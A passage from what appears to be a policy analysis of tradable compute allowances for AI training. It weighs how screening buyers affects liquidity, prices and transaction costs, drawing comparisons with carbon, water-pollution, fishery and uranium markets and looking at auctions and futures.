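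The members could limit these abuses by combining the rules. Buyers that met the published criteria would qualify automatically for ordinary purchases. For a purchase large enough to affect the balance between rivals, any state could delay the sale for a month by naming the criterion it thought the buyer had failed, and a panel would then decide. An objection without evidence would delay the sale by a month at most. Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on who sat on the panel, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that any tiebreaker acceptable to one would be acceptable to the other.

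## What screening does to market liquidity

Screening buyers tends to reduce liquidity for everyone else in the market. Liquidity is how quickly a trader can buy or sell allowances in quantity without moving the price much. With fewer buyers, those who remain have more bargaining power, and sellers get a lower price. If the regulator rules on each sale, trades also take longer, and neither side knows whether a deal will go through.

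### Eight holders and five approved buyers

Suppose eight holders have equal shares of a compute market and all may sell. If all eight may also buy, each buyer has seven possible sellers, which makes 8 × 7 = 56 seller-buyer pairs. If the regulator approves only five of the holders as buyers, 5 × 7 = 35 pairs remain.

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Eight buyers with 12.5 per cent each give 8 × 12.5² = 1,250, and five buyers with 20 per cent each give 5 × 20² = 2,000. The American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

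Suppose one holder auctions a block of allowances, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder's value for a unit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 16. With n bidders, the price averages 16(n − 1)/(n + 1), and the winner's value averages 16n/(n + 1).

| Who may bid | Bidders | Average price | Average value to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other holder | 7 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
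| Approved buyers, if the seller isn't one of them | 5 | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| Approved buyers, if the seller is one of them | 4 | 9.6 | 12.8 |

A seller that isn't on the register loses 1.3 per unit on average. Half of that is a real loss, because the allowances go to a firm that gets less out of them. The other half goes to the approved buyers, who therefore have a reason to lobby for a strict register.

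These figures assume that whether a buyer passes the screen is unrelated to what it would pay. In the earlier example with three firms, C could pay 12 for a unit, while B could pay only 10, because C skimped on safeguards and put other people at risk. If C can't buy, A loses its highest bidder, but the fall in price overstates what society loses.

The lower price also gives a firm less reason to stop training for safety's sake and sell its spare allowances. If screening cuts the price from 12 to 9.6, the firm earns a fifth less from the sale.

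### The cost of closing a sale

Stavins (1995), in *Transaction Costs and Tradeable Permits*, argued that economists had often exaggerated the savings from emissions trading because they ignored the cost of making a trade. His shorter article in *Resources*, "Transaction Costs and Markets for Pollution Control", lists three sources of these costs: finding a partner, bargaining, and monitoring and enforcing the trade. He warns governments against requiring approval before trades, because this raises these costs and discourages trading.

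Screening can cost firms more than they spend on fees and paperwork, because it also prevents some trades. Suppose B wants to buy from A, and together the two firms would gain 1 per unit. An application costs them 8, whatever the size of the sale, and the regulator refuses one application in five. On 20 units, they can expect to gain 0.8 × 20 − 8 = 8, so they apply. On 8 units, they would lose 1.6 on average, so they don't. They spend nothing on fees or paperwork for the second sale, but they lose the 8 they would have gained without screening.

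Delay in getting permission adds to this when allowances expire. If an allowance expires on 31 December, a firm that agrees to buy it in November but gets permission in January cannot use it.

Transaction costs can also weaken the independence property, which means that allowances end up with the same users regardless of who receives them first. According to Stavins's Resources article, the property survives if each additional unit costs the same to trade. If the cost per unit rises with the size of the sale, the final allocation stays closer to the initial one. Screening could easily raise costs in this way, since a regulator would probably examine large purchases more closely. A compute regulator would then have to be more careful than a carbon regulator about who gets the allowances first.

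### When only a few developers would buy anyway

Few developers train the most advanced models, so a market limited to the largest training runs would be thin even if anyone could buy. Whether screening makes it much thinner depends on whom it excludes. If only four of the eight holders ever want to buy, a register of five approved buyers that includes those four blocks no sales, even though it cuts the possible buyer-seller pairs from 56 to 35.

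If one of the four bidders fails the test, though, the average price falls more than it would in a busy market. By the auction formula, going from four bidders to three lowers it from 9.6 to 8, or 17 per cent. Going from 20 bidders to 15 also removes a quarter of them, but lowers the price only from 14.5 to 14, or 3 per cent.

Compute already trades slowly, even without a cap or buyer screening. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes how an AI company's chief operating officer calls a cloud provider to ask for a price, which makes it hard to shop around. Almost every deal has its own terms. A month-long screening review might add little to the time it takes to negotiate a contract as large as Anthropic's for Colossus 1, but it could prevent a small purchase by a firm that needs the compute next week.

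A cap that also covered running finished models would bring in many more buyers, most of them wanting small amounts. If a full safety audit cost these small buyers more than their allowances were worth, screening could turn a fairly busy market into a thin one.

### Carbon markets that kept outsiders out

South Korea opened its carbon market in 2015 and, until 2021, let only the firms it regulated and three state-run banks trade there. Umweltbundesamt (2021), Germany's environment agency, reports that holders traded only 3 per cent of Korea's allowances in the first three-year phase. The figure for the first phase of the EU market, where banks and funds could trade, was just under 25 per cent.

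The closed market was only one reason for the gap. Sales of 2015 allowances came to 0.3 per cent of that year's cap and sales of 2017 allowances to 6 per cent, a more than twentyfold increase in tonnage while outsiders were still shut out. Korean firms received most of their allowances free, so many had no need to buy. They could also save allowances or borrow from future years, under rules that kept changing. In a government survey, only 8 per cent of firms said they wanted to profit from trading, and the rest preferred to trade as little as possible. Three per cent of participants accounted for 55 per cent of the volume.

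Korea later let in financial firms, and trading grew from under 6 million tons in 2015 to about 111 million in 2024, according to Asia Economy's *10th Anniversary of Emissions Trading System* (2025). But the government had also begun to auction allowances and had tied the number a firm could save to the number it sold, so the entry of financial firms doesn't explain all of the growth. Volumes were still low in February 2025, when Korea widened access again, according to S&P Global's *South Korea expands ETS to enhance market effectiveness*.

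Korean officials had hesitated to admit outsiders because they feared that profit-seeking traders would only push up prices, as Joo reports in *Only Prices Soar... The Stalled 'Third-Party Participation in Carbon Emission Trading'*. Prices swung widely even without those traders, rising from about 8,700 won in early 2015 to 40,900 in December 2019, then falling by half within seven months. Umweltbundesamt thinks low liquidity contributed to the rise, because firms with spare allowances held on to them and there were no traders to sell instead.

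China has also limited its national carbon market to the companies it regulates. *China's national carbon market maintains stable operation in 2025* (Chen, Gao and Zhu, 2026) reports that they traded 235 million tonnes that year. The market covers about 8 billion tonnes, according to ICAP (2025), a forum of governments with carbon markets, so turnover was about 3 per cent. That matches Korea's first phase, but again the exclusion of other traders is only one possible cause. dena's *China and the EU* points out that China sets no fixed cap and gives companies free allowances in proportion to their output. Only companies that pollute more than their industry's benchmark have to buy any, so many Chinese firms would have little reason to trade even if banks could take part.

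Neither country's experience shows what would happen if a regulator barred careless users of compute. Korea kept out banks and brokers, which aren't emitters themselves but help a market by buying when few users want to buy and selling when few want to sell. A compute regulator would have the least reason to exclude such firms, because they can't lose control of a model if they never run chips.

### Pollution trades that needed approval

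Wisconsin's Fox River comes closer to a market in which a regulator examines each sale. In 1981 the state let paper mills and sewage plants trade rights to discharge waste that uses up the river's oxygen. Early studies predicted savings of about $7 million a year, but *Economic Prescriptions for Environmental Problems* (Hahn, 1989) reports one trade in the first six years.

The state had to modify or reissue the firms' permits for each trade, and the buyer had to show that it needed the extra rights. Wanting to save on running costs didn't count, although the state had set up the scheme mainly to give firms more flexibility in how they cut pollution. A buyer also couldn't be sure how a purchase would affect the renewal of its permit, which lasted only five years.

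Hahn gives other reasons for the lack of trade. The rules split the river into clusters of six or seven firms to prevent pollution from building up at two points, and firms could trade only within their cluster. The paper mills were few and large enough to influence the price, and the sewage plants were public utilities, which may not try to minimise costs as a private firm would. With only one trade, nobody can say how much of the failure was due to the approval rules. But a compute market could easily have six or seven main participants too, so the failure on the Fox River is more relevant to it than the success of the EU carbon market.

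American air pollution rules offer a cleaner comparison. The "bubble" policy let a factory exceed the limit at one chimney if it made up for it at another. At first, the federal government had to approve every bubble. From 1981, some states could approve them under general rules. Hahn counts 42 federally approved bubbles, which saved about $300 million (roughly $7 million each), and 89 state-approved ones, which saved $135 million (roughly $1.5 million each). This pattern is consistent with lower fixed approval costs making smaller deals worthwhile, though the two groups also differed in date and place.

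Only 2 of those 131 bubbles involved a trade between separate firms. Hahn attributes this preference for internal trades to the high cost of trading with other firms. If approval were slow, a company with many data centres could likewise shift compute among its own projects while a smaller rival waited for permission to buy.

From 1982 to 1987, American refineries traded rights to add lead to petrol, and this trading went much better. According to Stavins's Resources article, the government imposed few administrative requirements, and refineries already had experience of making deals with one another. A gram of lead was also the same product whoever added it. Those conditions are harder to reproduce where the regulator cares who the buyer is.

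### What ownership limits cost in Alaska's fisheries

Restrictions can reduce the value of a right even in a market with plenty of traders. Since 1995, American regulators have capped the catch of halibut and sablefish off Alaska and divided it into tradable quota. To protect small operators and fishing towns, they sorted the quota into classes. A company can own Class A quota, lease it out and use it on a vessel of any size. With some exceptions for early participants, quota in the other classes must belong to an individual who is on board when the crew catches the fish. Most of those classes also limit the length of the vessel.

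*Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs* (Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew, 2015) uses confidential sales records to measure what these limits cost. It compares the prices of restricted and unrestricted quota from 2000 to 2011, adjusting for fishing area, year and season.

| Quota | Vessels | Halibut price below Class A, per pound | Sablefish price below Class A, per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
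| Class B | Over 60 feet | $2.63 | $1.39 |
| Class C | Up to 60 feet | $3.04 | $1.61 |
| Class D | Up to 35 feet | $5.24 | No such class |

The $2.63 price gap between Class A and Class B halibut quota is the most useful one for a compute regulator. Vessels of the same type and length landed fish under both classes, so the boats can't explain the difference. It measures how much more buyers would pay to be free to own quota through a company, lease it and stay ashore.

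Regulators also put some quota into indivisible blocks and limited how many blocks one person could hold. Blocked halibut quota sold for $1.55 to $3.31 a pound less than unblocked quota of the same class. Kroetz and colleagues estimate that the two sets of rules together reduced the halibut fishery's value by 25 per cent (roughly $120 million) and the sablefish fishery's by 9 per cent (roughly $40 million).

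More than 2,600 people held halibut quota, and brokers helped them trade it, so a shortage of traders doesn't explain these losses. The rules lowered prices by limiting what an owner could do with the quota. A compute regulator that approved hundreds of buyers could still cause a similar loss, for example by banning leasing. However, only about 1 per cent of the halibut sales were of Class A quota, so the comparison rests on few trades. The study also leaves out whatever the fishing towns gained. Regulators often impose such restrictions in markets for fish, water and air pollution to protect jobs or keep pollution away from poor neighbourhoods, as Aspelund (2025) notes, so a lower price doesn't prove that a restriction was a mistake.

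### Approving buyers before they trade

A register of screened buyers avoids most of the delay, because a buyer already on it can close a purchase in a day. It also spreads the fixed cost of the review over all the buyer's trades, so small trades become worthwhile again.

A register of approved buyers still excludes those that failed screening, and it can shrink suddenly. If a regulator had suspended two of five equal buyers in July 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their break-ins, the Herfindahl index of buyer concentration would have jumped from 2,000 to 3,333 just as the suspended firms might have wanted to sell. Staggering routine reviews would help keep buyers from dropping out together, but a single incident could still implicate several.

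### Separating the right to hold from the right to use

Uranium traders can sell a dangerous material without handing it over. Mining companies deliver uranium concentrate to a few conversion plants, including ones in Canada, France and the United States, and each plant keeps accounts of who owns how much. When one owner sells to another, the plant changes the entries and the drums stay where they are. Investment funds such as the Sprott Physical Uranium Trust own uranium this way, although they have no reactors. An owner would need the proper licences to take the uranium away.

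A compute regulator could set up two kinds of account in its registry. Anyone who passed an identity check could open a holding account and trade allowances. Only a buyer that had passed the safety, security and strategic tests could move allowances into a use account and surrender them for compute. If ten banks joined the eight holders, there would be 18 possible sellers and, with five approved users, 15 possible buyers. Each buyer could buy from 17 others, so the number of possible buyer-seller pairs would rise from 35 to 255.

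The banks would make sales faster without creating new demand for compute. A bank will pay only what it expects an approved user to pay later, less a margin, so a holder could sell at once, but the price would still depend on demand from five final buyers. Korea's experience suggests that a token effort would achieve little. In 2019 it appointed two state-run banks to buy and sell allowances every day. Experts told Umweltbundesamt that this narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, but the banks accounted for only 0.5 per cent of sales of that year's main allowance.

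Holding accounts would also make it easier to buy allowances to deny them to a rival, since the buyer would no longer need to pose as a user. The regulator could limit how much each outsider holds. Korea considered a ceiling of 200,000 tons for each third party, and the firms it consulted said this would ease their fear of price surges, according to Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply-Demand Imbalance with Third-Party Liquidity*. The limit would have to apply to each ultimate parent, or one owner could avoid it by opening several accounts.

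The comparison with uranium fails because of who holds the goods. A conversion plant keeps the drums of uranium, so an unlicensed owner can't use them, but chips are usually held by people who can switch them on. A firm with no use account could run its chips anyway and face the penalty afterwards, so the split works only if inspectors can tell that a data centre is running without allowances.

### Selling at regular auctions

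Auctions bring scattered buyers together on one day and produce a public price. Stavins thinks transaction costs strengthen the case for auctioning allowances instead of giving them away, because the initial allocation may affect the final one when trading has such costs. A fixed timetable would also suit screening, since buyers could apply for approval in time for the next auction. Holders with spare allowances could add them to the sale.

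Korea has auctioned emission allowances monthly since January 2019, at first offering between 550,000 and 1 million at a time. To prevent abuse of market power, it limited each bidder to 15 per cent of a sale, which is partly why some auctions didn't sell out. Under the same rule, five approved buyers could take at most 75 per cent between them. A regulator would need at least seven bidders to sell everything.

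A looser limit is also risky, because a few bidders who meet every month can easily learn to keep their bids low. Korea sets a minimum price from recent market prices, but a thin compute market might have few recent prices, and the same buyers would have set them.

### Moving the price risk without moving the compute

A future is a contract that sets a price today for a trade at a later date. Gupta reports in *AI compute has a governance problem* that three regulated exchanges have announced competing futures on compute. One of them, CME Group, announced a partnership on 12 May 2026. Salmon expects hedge funds and other speculators to spread the risk of building data centres and provide liquidity.

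If a contract settles in cash, no compute changes hands. Suppose B plans to buy 20 allowances in December and fears that the price will rise, so it buys 20 futures at 9 each. If the price in December is 12, B receives 20 × 3 = 60 from the other side of the contract. B then pays 240 for the allowances, for a net cost of 180, as planned. The other side could be a pension fund, a chip maker or even C, and the regulator needn't test any of them for safety.

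This protects B against a high price but not against a refusal. If the regulator turns B down in December, B has 60 in cash and no compute. The contract also has to track the price of allowances. Futures on chip rental could mislead a holder of allowances. A tighter cap would raise the price of allowances but might make chips cheaper to rent, as owners looked for customers with the right to run them.

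Futures on allowances would avoid that mismatch, but they would have to be settled against a price from the thin market itself. With five approved buyers, a firm that held 1,000 futures could gain 1,000 on them by paying enough for a few real allowances to raise the price by 1. An exchange could reduce this danger by settling against the average of several auctions and limiting each trader's position. Gupta argues that rules for compute futures have not kept pace with the products.

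### Would a slow market be good enough?

A compute market in which sales are rare and slow may be acceptable. A sale that doesn't happen leaves total compute within the cap. Stavins points out that a trading scheme in which nobody trades costs no more than a rule making every polluter cut emissions by the same amount. In the worst case, then, a compute market would become a fixed limit for each firm, which governments could have chosen anyway. If one bad sale could lead to a catastrophe, preventing it seems worth the loss of some profitable trades.

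Delay and expense stop good sales as well as bad ones, and may stop the good ones first. In the three-firm example, careless C and careful A together gained 3 a unit when C bought from A, but only 2 when A earned enough to buy from C instead. If closing a sale cost 2.5 a unit, C's harmful purchase would go through and A's beneficial one wouldn't.

Freezing the market entirely would stop both the harmful sale and the beneficial one. On 20 units, counting the firms' profits and other people's risk, the harmful sale did a net harm of 20 and the beneficial one did a net good of 120, mostly by taking compute away from C. A freeze would therefore do more good than harm only if harmful sales of this kind were more than six times as common as beneficial ones. Even if C's risk were 50 a unit instead of 5, the harmful sale would do a net harm of 920 and the beneficial one a net good of 1,020, so harmful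 sales would still have to be slightly more common than beneficial ones to justify a freeze.

Whether most sales would move compute to riskier or safer buyers depends largely on who holds the allowances at the start. If the regulator gives them to careful developers, most sales can only move compute to riskier buyers, and a slow market helps keep it where it is. If the regulator allocates them by past use, careless firms may receive a large share, and a slow market will leave it with them. A careful new developer, with no past use, would get no allowances and have trouble buying them.

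A regulator could also let a sale go through the same day if the buyer had a lower risk per unit than the seller and the purchase didn't give it too large a share of the market. A large purchase by a buyer with a higher risk per unit than the seller would wait for a full review. The regulator would need up-to-date assessments of both buyers and sellers, so it would have to examine every large holder, including those that never buy.
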